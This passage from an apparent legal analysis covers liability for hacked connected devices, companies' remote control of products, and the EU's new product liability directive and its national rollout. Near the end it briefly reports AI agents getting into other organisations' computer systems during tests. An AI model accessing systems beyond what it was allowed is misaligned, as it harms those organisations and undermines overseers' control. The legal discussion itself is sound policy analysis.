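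Many contracts also require disputes to go to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and often forbid customers to bring claims as a group. After hackers broke into Ring home cameras, a federal judge in California sent buyers' claims to arbitration in 2021. A badly injured person can still win an arbitration. But a customer with a $300 loss is unlikely to start one alone, and arbitrators' decisions set no precedent.

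Contract terms usually don't bind someone who never accepted them. A pedestrian hit by a hacked car can therefore sue despite the owner's contract, but it is less clear whether the terms bind the owner's guests and children. Crootof quotes lawyers who advise companies to build the equivalent of a click-through agreement into the device, so that anyone who uses it accepts the terms.

### When the loss is only money

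A customer who is not bound by the contract's terms may still face the economic-loss rule, which generally bars tort claims for financial loss without injury to a person or property. Judges leave such losses to contract law because the parties could have agreed on who would bear them. In most states, damage to the defective product itself also counts as economic loss.

Suppose a faulty update switches off a thermostat during a cold spell. The usual results would be:

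| What happens | Loss | Can the owner sue in tort? |
|---|---|---|
| The thermostat stops working for good | $250 | No, only under the contract |
| A shop is too cold to open for two days | $3,000 in sales | Usually not |
| Pipes freeze, burst and flood the house | $20,000 | Yes, because other property is damaged |
| An elderly resident suffers hypothermia | $100,000 | Yes |

The rule therefore does little harm to someone with a physical injury. It matters more for prevention, because a company that disables 100,000 devices worth $250 each causes a $25 million loss for which tort law imposes little liability.

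Courts differ in how they apply the rule. In *Dittman v. UPMC*, hackers stole the personal data of about 62,000 employees of a Pennsylvania hospital group and used some of it to file false tax returns. In 2018, the state's supreme court let the employees sue for their financial losses because the employer's duty to store the data carefully did not come from a contract. A smart-lock company that collects customers' entry codes might face a similar argument, although the case did not involve a device.

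### Suing before anyone has exploited the flaw

Owners who learn of a security flaw may want to sue before anyone gets hurt. To sue in an American federal court, they need standing, which requires an actual injury or one that is "certainly impending".

In *Cahen v. Toyota Motor Corporation*, owners sued several carmakers over computer systems that a hacker might control. They did not allege that anyone had hacked their cars. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in 2015, and the Ninth Circuit agreed in 2017 that the risk was speculative. The owners also said they had paid too much for insecure cars, but they did not point to any drop in resale prices.

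The owners in *Flynn v. FCA US LLC* had better facts, because researchers had taken over a Jeep. In 2018 the judge let most of the case continue, since the owners might prove that the flaw had made their vehicles less valuable. In 2020 the judge dismissed the case because the owners had shown no evidence of lower resale prices or of anyone selling at a loss. The researchers' takeover, a test conducted with a journalist, was the only known hack among 1.2 million vehicles. The Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2022 because the owners lacked standing, so it did not decide whether the Jeeps were defective.

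A driver injured by a hacker could still sue under either ruling, but the rulings remove one reason for manufacturers to fix flaws early. If the flaw had reduced the value of each vehicle by $100, a successful suit for all 1.2 million would have cost the companies $120 million before anyone was hurt. Without such suits, a manufacturer can weigh the cost of better security against the much smaller expected cost of a few injuries. However, every connected product has undiscovered flaws, and compensating every owner whenever a researcher finds one could cost far more than the harm the flaw ever causes.

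### The hacker's crime

When a hacker uses a company's device to harm the device's owner, the company will usually argue that the crime was a superseding cause. American courts have long disagreed about how much a business must do to guard against criminals.

*Stahlecker v. Ford Motor Company*, which Nebraska's highest court decided in 2003, favours manufacturers. A woman's car broke down in a remote area, where a man found and murdered her. Her parents' claim failed because the car company had no reason to expect the crime. In *Addis v. Steele* (1995), by contrast, a Massachusetts appeals court held an inn liable for guests' injuries in a fire that an arsonist had set. The inn had no adequate escape route, so injuries were foreseeable however a fire started. Landlords in most states can also be liable if poor security in a shared hallway lets an attacker in.

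A smart lock resembles the hallway more than the broken-down car, because its purpose is to keep intruders out. The comparison is less clear for a coffee machine that a hacker overheats. Its designers had to prevent fires, but they may never have considered that someone could deliberately start one over the internet.

Whether a company should have foreseen an attack depends largely on what it knew. Fichtner and Strader (2022), in *Will Products Liability Litigation Help Protect IoT Users from Cyber-Physical Attacks?*, doubt that a general risk of hacking makes an attack on a particular device "highly foreseeable", since billions of devices are in use and verified physical attacks are rare. Researchers at RAND, whose work Peck cites, assume that criminal hacking is foreseeable, particularly where a vulnerability is already known. These views are compatible, because a company can reasonably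 call an attack unexpected if it had never heard of the flaw, but not if a researcher had warned it six months earlier. *Dittman* supports holding the warned company responsible, because the Pennsylvania court held that the hackers' crime did not relieve the employer of its duty to protect the data.

#### An assessment of product liability

Fichtner and Strader searched published American decisions and law reviews for product liability rulings about hackers gaining physical control of consumer devices. They found only *Cahen* and *Flynn*, and neither case had reached the question of what counts as a defect. Their search could not cover settlements or arbitrations, and one reason for the lack of successful claims may be that few people had been injured.

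They expected little progress soon, because an injured person would still have to prove that weak security was a defect. The cost test does not require a coffee machine to be as secure as a nuclear weapon. A hack alone does not prove a defect, since anything online is vulnerable to some degree. Negligence is also hard to prove, because the industry has no settled standard of care.

Peck is more optimistic about the law but agrees that proposing a safer design is difficult, because the injured person's experts may have to examine and "fix" millions of lines of code. Peck predicts that courts will eventually stop requiring such a proposal and ask instead what safety consumers reasonably expect. Experts can describe a safer design much more easily when the flaw is simple, such as every camera leaving the factory with the password "admin".

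Fichtner and Strader compare connected devices with cars in the 1960s and 1970s, when a wave of lawsuits pushed manufacturers towards safer designs. Those lawsuits followed serious injuries to thousands of drivers. Liability law would be a poor way to improve security if it led to safer devices only after a similar number of pacemakers had been hacked.

### Passwords, updates and home networks

A company that could have foreseen the hack can still blame the customer for letting the hacker in. According to Fichtner and Strader, someone who keeps using a device after a warning without installing the fix may recover nothing, because a court may find that they accepted the risk. Connecting the device to an unsecured network could also shift some or all of the blame to the customer. The RAND researchers suggest that car owners who reject a security update could themselves be liable if a hacker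 then uses the car to injure someone.

This is a form of the human-in-the-loop defence because it treats the customer as the person supervising the device's security. The customer must notice warnings, judge how serious they are and act in time, usually with no training and no way to see what the software is doing. Uber's safety driver was employed to supervise the car, whereas someone who buys a light bulb may not know that it has software.

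Ring used this argument in 2019, after a hacker spoke to an eight-year-old girl through the camera in her bedroom. The company said its own systems were secure and customers had reused passwords stolen from other websites. That was probably true of many break-ins, but the US Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2023 that Ring had ignored repeated warnings about this kind of attack, and that hackers had seriously compromised about 55,000 American customers' accounts. Ring did not require a second login check until 2020, after the publicity, which suggests it could have blocked many of the attacks without relying on customers to choose better passwords. It agreed to pay $5.8 million over these and other privacy failures.

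Sometimes the owner could not have secured the device better. The Mirai software took over huge numbers of cameras and other devices in 2016 by trying a short list of factory passwords, and some devices did not let the owner change the password.

Skipping an update is not always careless. Patients with the recalled pacemakers had to visit a clinic for the new software. Earlier updates of this kind had completely disabled about 0.003% of devices, a rate that would disable about 14 of the roughly 465,000 recalled pacemakers in the United States. A patient who depended on the pacemaker for every heartbeat could sensibly weigh that risk against the risk of an attack that nobody had carried out.

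The defence is fairer when the warning was clear, the fix was free and safe, and the customer ignored the warning for months. If that customer's car is then hacked and injures a pedestrian, a jury could reasonably put part of the fault on the customer. The missed update was still foreseeable and partly within the manufacturer's control, because the manufacturer could have designed the car to install urgent fixes automatically or to refuse to go online without them.

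### Crootof on remote control

Crootof thinks attention to hackers has obscured the power of the companies themselves. A company can do anything to a connected device that a hacker can, but its contract makes the action lawful. Crootof calls this power "remote interference", which covers altering a device, switching it off or ending a service it needs.

One argument is that connected devices make contracts cheaper to enforce. Lenders once had to send someone to repossess a car. This was expensive, and the agent had to leave if a confrontation looked likely, so lenders often phoned first and negotiated. Switching the car off remotely costs almost nothing and can be automated, so lenders no longer have that reason to call. Companies can also use sensors to detect when customers break a rule, which lets them enforce terms that customers could once safely ignore.

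Companies can abuse their remote control over connected devices. In 2017 a customer left angry comments and a one-star review of Garadget, an internet-connected garage door opener. Its inventor responded by cutting the customer's unit off from the server. The customer had not yet started using it, but someone who was already using theirs might have been left with an open garage.

Crootof argues that technology also hides the company's part in an injury. If a lender disables a car at a junction and a truck hits it, people notice the truck rather than the lender. Crootof gives the example of a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas that stopped when a delivery truck reversed towards it and stayed there until the truck hit it. Journalists blamed the truck driver, and few people asked why a company had put a vehicle on the road that could not back away. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except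 that the blame falls on a stranger.

Crootof's main proposal is a duty not to interfere remotely in ways that create a foreseeable risk of injury or property damage. Courts could develop it in several ways:

- They could presume that any waiver of liability for physical harm from remote interference is unenforceable.
- They could recognise an "interference defect" alongside defects in manufacturing, design and warnings.
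- They could require a specific warning shortly before a company acts. Connecticut already makes a lender give 15 days' notice before disabling collateral electronically, and explain what the borrower did wrong.
- They could treat the makers of pacemakers, fire alarms and similar devices as fiduciaries, who owe special loyalty to people who depend on them.
- They could hold a company liable more readily when its interference gives a criminal or careless driver the opportunity to cause harm.

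Remote control also saves lives, and a company that fears liability for each change might send fewer updates. In 2018 Tesla shortened the stopping distance of its Model 3 by 19 feet (about 6 metres) with a single update. The ability to disable a car also lets lenders offer credit to people who could not otherwise get it. Crootof would address this by varying the standard, with a stricter duty when a company interferes for its own benefit and a more lenient one when it is genuinely protecting users. Under that standard, the braking update and the Garadget case would be easy to tell apart, but it would be harder to classify an update that fixes a security flaw and also removes a feature the company no longer wants to pay for.

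### Smith on closeness after the sale

Product liability law traditionally judges a product as it was when it left the seller, assuming the seller then lost control of it. Smith (2013), in *Proximity-Driven Liability*, argues that this assumption is out of date because sellers increasingly know where their products are, who uses them and how, and can change them remotely. Smith calls this combination of information, access and control "proximity", and argues that it could expand sellers' obligations to anyone their products endanger.

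The clearest case is a warning about a danger that the company discovers after the sale. An influential restatement of American law, published in 1998, described such warnings as "daunting" and potentially very expensive. Cheaper communication changes the result under the cost test for negligence. Suppose a company has sold 100,000 door locks and finds a flaw that will probably cause one $100,000 injury. Tracing the owners and sending them letters might cost $3 per owner, or $300,000 in total, which is more than the cost of the injury. A message through the lock's app costs almost nothing, so a company that fails to send one is careless.

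A duty to repair the product is more controversial. American courts have repeatedly refused to recognise a general duty to update, though there are a few exceptions, some of the strongest in aviation. Even critics of the duty accept it when the danger is exceptional and the manufacturer can find the users and regain control of the product. The manufacturer of a connected lock can do both whenever the lock contacts the company's server.

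In 2019, as Hurricane Dorian approached the United States, Tesla temporarily removed a software limit on the range of some cars so that their owners could escape. Peck asks what would happen if Tesla refused to do this in a later storm and a driver ran out of charge. Few people would accept that a company may leave someone in danger when it can easily help remotely, even though Tesla could argue that the driver had bought the shorter range and should have charged the car.

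Smith also expects the reverse effect, in which companies facing greater or less certain liability may seek even more information and control to manage the risk. That could make products safer, but it could also give companies more of the power that worries Crootof. If close contact creates duties, a company could also limit those duties by ending support early, which would leave owners with unpatched devices and nobody to fix them.

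### Security duties and what a breach is worth

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act addresses that problem directly. It covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network, and requires manufacturers to design products securely, sell them without known exploitable flaws and provide security updates for a support period. The period must normally be at least five years, unless people would expect to use the product for less time. The duties take effect in stages:

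| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The regulation enters into force |
| 11 June 2026 | Rules on the bodies that assess products begin to apply |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining duties apply, including secure design and updates |

Products on the market before the last date are exempt from most of the new duties unless someone substantially modifies them, but the reporting duty still applies to them. Cars and medical devices are outside the regulation because they have their own security rules.

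Britain has had a narrower law since April 2024. It bans easily guessed default passwords on consumer devices and makes manufacturers state how long they will provide security updates. In the United States, federal law set no minimum level of security for consumer devices in 2022. Fichtner and Strader wrote that year that there was no legal minimum at all, but California had required "reasonable" security features since January 2020. Since 2023, manufacturers seeking federal approval for a connected medical device have had to submit a plan for finding and fixing its security flaws.

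Regulators, rather than injured people, enforce most of these laws. The Cyber Resilience Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but gives individuals no direct right to compensation. Consumer organisations can sue over breaches that harm consumers collectively. An injured person could cite a breach as evidence of carelessness under national law, and the EU's new product liability directive gives breaches of safety rules more weight. California's statute expressly gives no basis for a private lawsuit. A claimant could still argue that it shows what reasonable care requires, but the company would reply that the legislature left enforcement to government lawyers.

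American medical devices are an exception, because a claim may depend on proving a breach. Federal law blocks many state-law claims over high-risk devices, such as pacemakers, that have passed the strictest form of federal review. A patient can often proceed only by showing that the manufacturer broke a federal requirement that state law also recognises. A broken promise to fix security flaws might meet that test.

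A breach also has to be connected to the injury. If a company sells a camera with an illegal default password, but the hacker enters through a flaw in the company's servers, the password did not cause the harm.

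## Europe's new product liability law

An injured person who cannot sue under the Cyber Resilience Act may still have a claim under EU product liability law. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) replaces the 1985 directive for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The new directive treats software as a product, makes defects easier to prove and keeps manufacturers responsible for flaws their own updates introduce.

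The new law also keeps a 1985 rule that directly affects both defences. A manufacturer whose defective product injures a bystander cannot reduce what it owes because somebody else was also to blame.

The law is a directive, which governments must write into national law. It consists of binding articles and introductory paragraphs called recitals, which help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them. Much of the detail about software and inattentive users is in the recitals, so courts have some room to disagree about it.

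### From the 1985 directive to the new one

The 1985 directive made producers liable without proof of carelessness, but the injured person had to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Its drafters had physical goods in mind, and lawyers argued for decades about whether software counted as a product. The directive also excused a producer if the defect probably arose after the sale. That rule works better for a product that stays the same after it is sold, such as a kettle, than for a robot whose software changes every month.

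In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose liability rules for robots. Its resolution suggested compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and considering whether the most sophisticated autonomous robots should eventually be treated as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected to this last idea in a 2018 open letter. Electronic personhood could have given manufacturers another party to blame, possibly one unable to pay compensation. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies concluded in 2019 that robots did not need legal personality.

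Parliament had dropped the idea by October 2020, when a second resolution focused on operators. It included a draft law that would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable, up to €2 million for death or injury. Operators of other AI systems would have had to prove they were not at fault. Neither group could have avoided liability by blaming the system's autonomy, but both could have relied on force majeure, which could include an extraordinary storm.

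In September 2022 the Commission instead proposed the new product liability directive and a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It later withdrew the AI Liability Directive.

### When a robot is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test is what the public at large may expect, not what the particular victim expected. American plaintiffs generally must propose a reasonable alternative design, but the text does not require this of the injured person. A safer design would still be useful evidence, since German courts applying the 1985 rule often asked what precautions had been possible and reasonable.

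Courts must consider all the circumstances, and several of those listed in Article 7 bear directly on the delivery robot:

- **Foreseeable use.** This includes some misuse. Recital 31 gives the example of a machine user's foreseeable "lack of concentration". A robot that is safe only if a supervisor never looks away for a whole shift may therefore be defective.
- **Other products.** A manufacturer has to allow for the foreseeable effects of devices that people will use with its own, for example in a smart home.
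- **Learning after sale.** A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, according to recital 32.
- **Security.** A weakness that lets a hacker in can be a defect, particularly if the product breaks a security rule that affects safety.

A manufacturer cannot make an unsafe product safe by listing its dangers. If the manual rules out use in heavy rain but the robot will still drive in it, this exclusion is relevant to what people may expect but does not by itself determine whether the robot is defective. Similarly, under recital 17, the robot's manufacturer is not liable for a failure of the mobile network, but a robot that becomes dangerous when it loses its signal could be defective.

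A recall, a later update or the existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect, so the pedestrian cannot win just by pointing to a rival robot with a better rain sensor.

The EU's new product liability directive makes manufacturers of products and components liable, along with importers and some other businesses when the manufacturer is outside the EU. If nobody can identify a responsible company in the EU, a shop or other distributor can become liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month. These rules would help someone injured by a drone whose manufacturer is outside the EU. The directive calls these businesses "economic operators", but the term does not cover a delivery company that merely runs a robot, or the employee who watches it.

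### Updates, alterations and unknowable risks

Article 11 lists the exemptions from liability, which the manufacturer has to prove. One covers defects that probably did not exist when the product went on sale. That exemption does not apply if the defect comes from software, an update, a connected service or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates, including through another company acting with the manufacturer's consent.

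Suppose the robot was safe when the delivery company bought it, but a later update made it ignore obstacles it detected with low confidence. The manufacturer is liable for that defect. If the delivery company installed unauthorised software instead, the manufacturer would probably be exempt. The delivery company might then count as a manufacturer if the change was substantial and the company put the altered robot to work. A change is normally substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that was not foreseen in the original risk assessment, and either increases the danger or creates a new one.

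Liability is harder to settle when the owner missed an update. Recital 51 would excuse a manufacturer that supplied a security update the owner did not install. But the delivery robot's owner is a company, and the victim is a pedestrian who had no say in whether the update was installed. Under Article 13, a third party's failure to act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. One way to reconcile the two provisions is to ask when the defect began. If the robot left the factory with the security flaw, the exemption for later defects never applied, and the delivery company's delay should not help the manufacturer. If the robot met every reasonable expectation when sold and became unsafe only as hackers' methods improved, the manufacturer has a much better argument, but it would still have to explain why it could not install the update remotely.

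The directive does not require anyone to provide updates, though the Cyber Resilience Act does for many products. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, and ordinary updates do not restart this period.

#### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A manufacturer is also exempt, under what lawyers call the development-risk defence, if no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company cannot use the defence merely because it never tested its robot on wet pavements. For a product still under the manufacturer's control, recital 52 refers to knowledge throughout that period, not just at the time of sale. Reports from other cities that the robots fail to detect people in the rain could therefore end the exemption.

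It is less clear how this defence applies to a neural network that fails in a rare combination of rain, glare and clothing. The manufacturer could say that no feasible amount of testing would have found that combination. The pedestrian could reply that engineers know such models fail in unexpected ways, so the defect is the lack of a safeguard against those failures, and anyone could have discovered that defect. Recital 32 supports the pedestrian's argument but does not abolish the defence, and courts will have to decide how specifically to describe the defect.

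### Access to evidence

Claimants in many European courts have traditionally had much less access to an opponent's files than American discovery allows. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can obtain relevant evidence from the defendant. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read a document. It can also require the manufacturer to present complicated data in an understandable form. Such an order might have helped the plaintiffs in the Florida state case against Tesla, who had 123,000 pages to work through.

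The manufacturer can also ask for disclosure. If it shows that it needs the evidence, a court could order the pedestrian to hand over phone records that might prove they were texting.

The duty covers only the parties to the case. If the pedestrian sues the manufacturer alone, they may be unable to get the delivery company's recording of the supervisor's screen unless national law provides another way. The pedestrian may therefore need to sue both companies even though the manufacturer could owe the whole award.

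### Presumptions of defect and causation

Claimants still have to prove a defect, damage and causation. Article 10 helps them with rebuttable presumptions, facts the court takes as true until the other side disproves them:

| What triggers it | What the court presumes | Example with the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | Defect | The manufacturer withholds the list of objects the robot detected |
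| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | The robot lacks a data recorder that the law requires |
| An obvious malfunction causes the damage in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | Defect | The robot speeds up when the supervisor presses "stop" |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation | The robot cannot detect people in rain, and it hits someone in rain |
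| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | Nobody can explain the model's decision, but the logs make a software fault likely |

The last presumption could make the biggest difference to robot cases. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of excessive difficulty, and claimants can show that difficulty without explaining how the AI system works. In countries where courts normally want near certainty, a pedestrian who can show only that a software fault is 60% likely can now win unless the manufacturer disproves the fault. The change may be smaller in Ireland, a common-law country.

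Once the court has presumed a defect and causation, the manufacturer loses if the accident stays unexplained. Leaving several explanations open is therefore a weaker tactic. The manufacturer has to produce evidence that the rain or the supervisor, and not a defect, caused the injury.

The presumptions would not make every failed claim succeed. In *Payne*, the worker's estate identified only possible causes, and a European court would still require a likely one. With ABB's engineering files, the court might have found one. Roland Mracek could argue that a surgical robot that shuts down with error messages has obviously malfunctioned. He would then have to link the shutdown to his injuries, and a court might not consider those injuries typical of a shutdown, because the same operation can cause them without a robot.

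Business lawyers think the presumptions go too far. *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a June 2026 commentary by the law firm Jones Day, warns that manufacturers of complex products will have to prove their products safe before the claimant has proved a defect. It notes that Sweden interprets the presumptions as reversing the burden of proof in practice, and that terms such as "obvious malfunction" and "excessive difficulty" are undefined. It also predicts more litigation, higher insurance costs and forced disclosure of confidential information.

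The complaint about vagueness is fair, and the first few years of cases will be expensive for both sides. But the claim about the burden of proof leaves out that, even under the broadest presumption, the claimant must still show that a defect or causal link is likely. According to recital 48, the aim is to avoid reversing the burden of proof.

### When several causes combine

Under Article 13, the manufacturer's liability "is not reduced or disallowed" where a defect and "an act or omission of a third party" both caused the damage. It "may be reduced or disallowed" where the damage was caused by both a defect and the fault of the injured person, or of someone for whom the injured person is responsible.

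When a pedestrian is injured, the supervisor, the delivery company, the city and any hacker are all third parties. Recital 55 gives hacking as an example. If a security weakness makes the product less safe than the public may expect, a criminal's use of that weakness does not reduce what the manufacturer must pay. The 1985 directive had almost the same rule on third parties, so the protection predates the arguments about robots, but explicitly applying it to hackers is new.

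Defendants can still use the human-in-the-loop defence against an injured supervisor. A driver hurt in a partly automated car while looking for a phone may recover less, or nothing, depending on how national courts weigh the fault. The same applies to the owner of a smart lock who ignored a security update for months. These people can cite Recital 31 to argue that the product was defective, since some inattention is foreseeable, but a court can accept that argument and still reduce the award.

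A manufacturer can also use someone else's conduct to argue that there was no defect, or that the defect did not cause the harm. If the supervisor deliberately steered a sound robot into the pedestrian, Article 13 would not help the pedestrian, because it applies only when a defect was also a cause. Manufacturers will therefore probably put more effort into disputing the defect and less into arguing over each party's share of the blame.

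#### Rain and other natural events

Article 13 does not mention natural events, and Article 11 has no exemption for force majeure, although Parliament's 2020 draft included one. If rain and a defective sensor together caused the collision, no provision lets the manufacturer reduce its liability because of the rain.

A claim can still fail because of the weather. A robot that slides on sheet ice after a freak temperature drop may be as safe as anyone could expect. Even if its rain sensor was faulty, the fault may not have caused the slide. Defendants can therefore still blame the environment by arguing that the product was not defective or that the defect did not cause the damage, but the presumptions make these arguments harder to win when the evidence is unclear. National courts will also have to decide when an extraordinary event breaks the causal link, since the directive does not define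 causation.

A person injured by a machine that was not defective cannot claim under the directive and has to rely on negligence, insurance or a separate strict liability rule, such as Germany's for aircraft, which the directive leaves in place. The directive covers destroyed personal data, but it does not cover purely financial loss or compensate companies.

### The delivery robot under European law

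Suppose the robot hits the pedestrian in an EU country, the loss is €100,000, and the court finds the robot defective. A judge assigns the same shares of fault as the American jury did earlier: 20% to the manufacturer, 30% to the delivery company, 25% to the city and 25% to the pedestrian. The court decides to reduce the award by the pedestrian's 25%. The table compares what the manufacturer owes under the directive with what it would owe in an American state that uses several liability, and adds some variations:

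| Accident | Several liability | Directive |
|---|---|---|
| As above | €20,000 | €75,000 |
| Pedestrian blameless; delivery company 50%, city 30%, manufacturer 20% | €20,000 | €100,000 |
| Injured supervisor 67% at fault, manufacturer 33% | €33,000, or nothing where the state has a 50% or 51% bar | Probably about €33,000, but the court may allow less or nothing |
| Robot not defective | Nothing | Nothing |

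In the first case, the pedestrian can collect the €75,000 even if the delivery company is bankrupt. American states with full joint and several liability can produce results close to the European one, so the contrast is with several liability, not American law as a whole.

If Article 13 had applied in *Benavides*, Tesla would have been liable for the full compensation for the two bystanders instead of a third of it, because the driver's 67% share would not have reduced what Tesla owed. The amount would probably have been much smaller than $129 million, because European courts tend to award less for pain and grief. The directive does not provide for punitive damages.

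#### What the manufacturer can recover from others

The manufacturer may not bear the whole €75,000, because it can seek contributions from other wrongdoers under national law. Germany's bill to implement the directive, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), would divide the loss mainly according to how far each party caused it. In the robot example, the manufacturer might recover €30,000 from the delivery company and €25,000 from the city, leaving it to pay €20,000, the same amount as under several liability.

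The directive's rule therefore does less for prevention than one might conclude from the first table, though it leaves the pedestrian better off whoever the manufacturer's customers are. A manufacturer deciding whether to fit a better rain sensor will consider the €20,000 it expects to bear in the end, plus the cost and risk of recovering the rest. If its customers are small delivery firms with little money, that risk is substantial, and the manufacturer has reason to build a safer robot or insist that they carry insurance. If they are large and solvent, or have promised in the purchase contract to reimburse it, its incentive to build a safer robot may be no stronger than in Florida.

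The law also lets a manufacturer agree not to seek repayment from a small software company for defective code. Even with such an agreement, the pedestrian can still sue the software company. But the manufacturer may have to pay for the supplier's mistake, so it should check the supplier's code.

### The position in December 2026

EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 8 December 2024 as the date the directive entered into force and 9 December 2026 as the deadline for national laws. The original text applied to products that went on the market "after 9 December 2026", while the old directive continued to cover products from before that date. Read literally, neither directive covered products that went on the market on 9 December. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May by changing the wording to "after 8 December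 2026".

Which law applies to a robot depends on when it first reaches the market. A delivery company's existing fleet stays under the old rules, possibly for years, unless someone substantially modifies the robots. Two identical robots could fall under different laws because the company bought one in November and the other in January. A major software update might move the older robot to the new rules, but lawyers will probably dispute which updates are major enough.

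Many countries were running late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from August, sorted all 27 member states by progress:

| Progress in August 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
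| Early steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since moved into the top row. Its parliament, the Bundestag, passed the law in the week of 5 October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reported on 1 December that the new German rules would cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. Austria was further behind. Its consultation closed on 12 November, and the government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a post on a small business blog.

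A missed deadline matters to injured people because a directive generally does not bind private companies until a country has written it into national law. Someone injured in Austria on 10 December by a brand-new robot could not sue the manufacturer directly under Article 13. An Austrian court would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible. That should be easy for the old rule on third parties and much harder for the new presumptions. The victim might also have a claim against the state for failing to write the directive into law on time.

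The Commission can take governments that miss deadlines to court, but it first sends them a formal notice. In 2026, it sent notices to many countries that had missed deadlines for energy and other laws and gave them two months to reply, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026).

#### Differences between countries

The directive generally forbids governments to make the rules stricter or more lenient, but it leaves some choices open and national drafts differ on others. The development-risk defence is the most important difference for robots. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and several other countries are keeping it, while Finland's draft leaves it out, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. A pedestrian in Hamburg would therefore have to argue about whether anyone could have discovered the neural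 network's rare failure, while a pedestrian in Helsinki would not.

Finland and Sweden also proposed less demanding wording for the presumption based on excessive difficulty, according to Reed Smith. The directive does not expressly allow this, so EU judges may have to decide whether it is lawful. Denmark's draft disclosure rules would let courts order a company to create new documents by compiling existing information, according to Inside Privacy. Finland's draft rules cover only how a company presents evidence it already has, and exclude fines for disobeying a disclosure order. A Finnish manufacturer that refuses to cooperate would still risk having its product presumed defective, which could cost it more than a fine.

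The German government's bill departs from the directive in a smaller way that could affect ordinary accidents. When a robot damages property, the bill would treat the fault of whoever physically controlled the property as the owner's own. If the pedestrian was carelessly wheeling a friend's bicycle when a robot hit it, the friend might recover less for the bicycle. The directive mentions only people for whom the injured person is responsible, which does not obviously include a friend who borrowed a bicycle.

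### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Because the new directive does not cover a delivery company that only operates the robot, a pedestrian who sues that company usually has to prove fault under national law. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made this easier. Courts could have ordered companies that make or use high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence about them. If the pedestrian proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output or its failure to produce one. For high-risk systems, such a breach could have included failing to monitor the system as its instructions required, so a supervisor's failure could have helped the pedestrian's claim against the delivery company. The proposal would not have affected the manufacturer's separate liability.

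The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The argument resumed in the European Parliament in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said nobody would call an exploding phone charger innovative, and asked for a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force.

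The phone charger is an odd example for Van Sparrentak's case, because a person hurt by a defective charger or delivery robot can already claim from the manufacturer without proving fault. But Kokalari's answer doesn't address compensation, because regulators enforce the AI Act mainly with fines, which don't go to the injured pedestrian. Breaking one of the Act's safety rules may help establish a defect under the new product liability law, but that is of little use in a claim against a delivery company whose employee was asleep.

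Much of the renewed pressure comes from incidents in which AI agents got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, said that several members of Parliament saw gaps in the law. They include Axel Voss, the German centre-right member who led work on the 2020 resolution, so the division is not simply between left and right.

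The product liability directive might not cover robots during testing either. A manufacturer is exempt if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Putting a product into service means using it for the first time in a commercial activity. If an unsold test car like Uber's in Tempe killed a pedestrian in Europe, a court would have to decide whether a trial on a public road was commercial use. If it was not, the victim's family would have to rely on negligence or on national rules for motor vehicles, such as Germany's strict liability for a car's keeper.

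## Laws that name the responsible party or bar a defence

Motor vehicle laws differ widely on crashes caused by software. Britain and Germany name someone who must pay the victim almost regardless of the cause, while several American states name a legal driver but leave payment to older law. California instead bars one particular defence.

### California's ban on blaming the machine's autonomy

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Its definition of AI covers systems that infer from their inputs how to act on a physical environment, which would include most delivery robots. The law binds the delivery company as well as the robot's developer, because the company used the AI.

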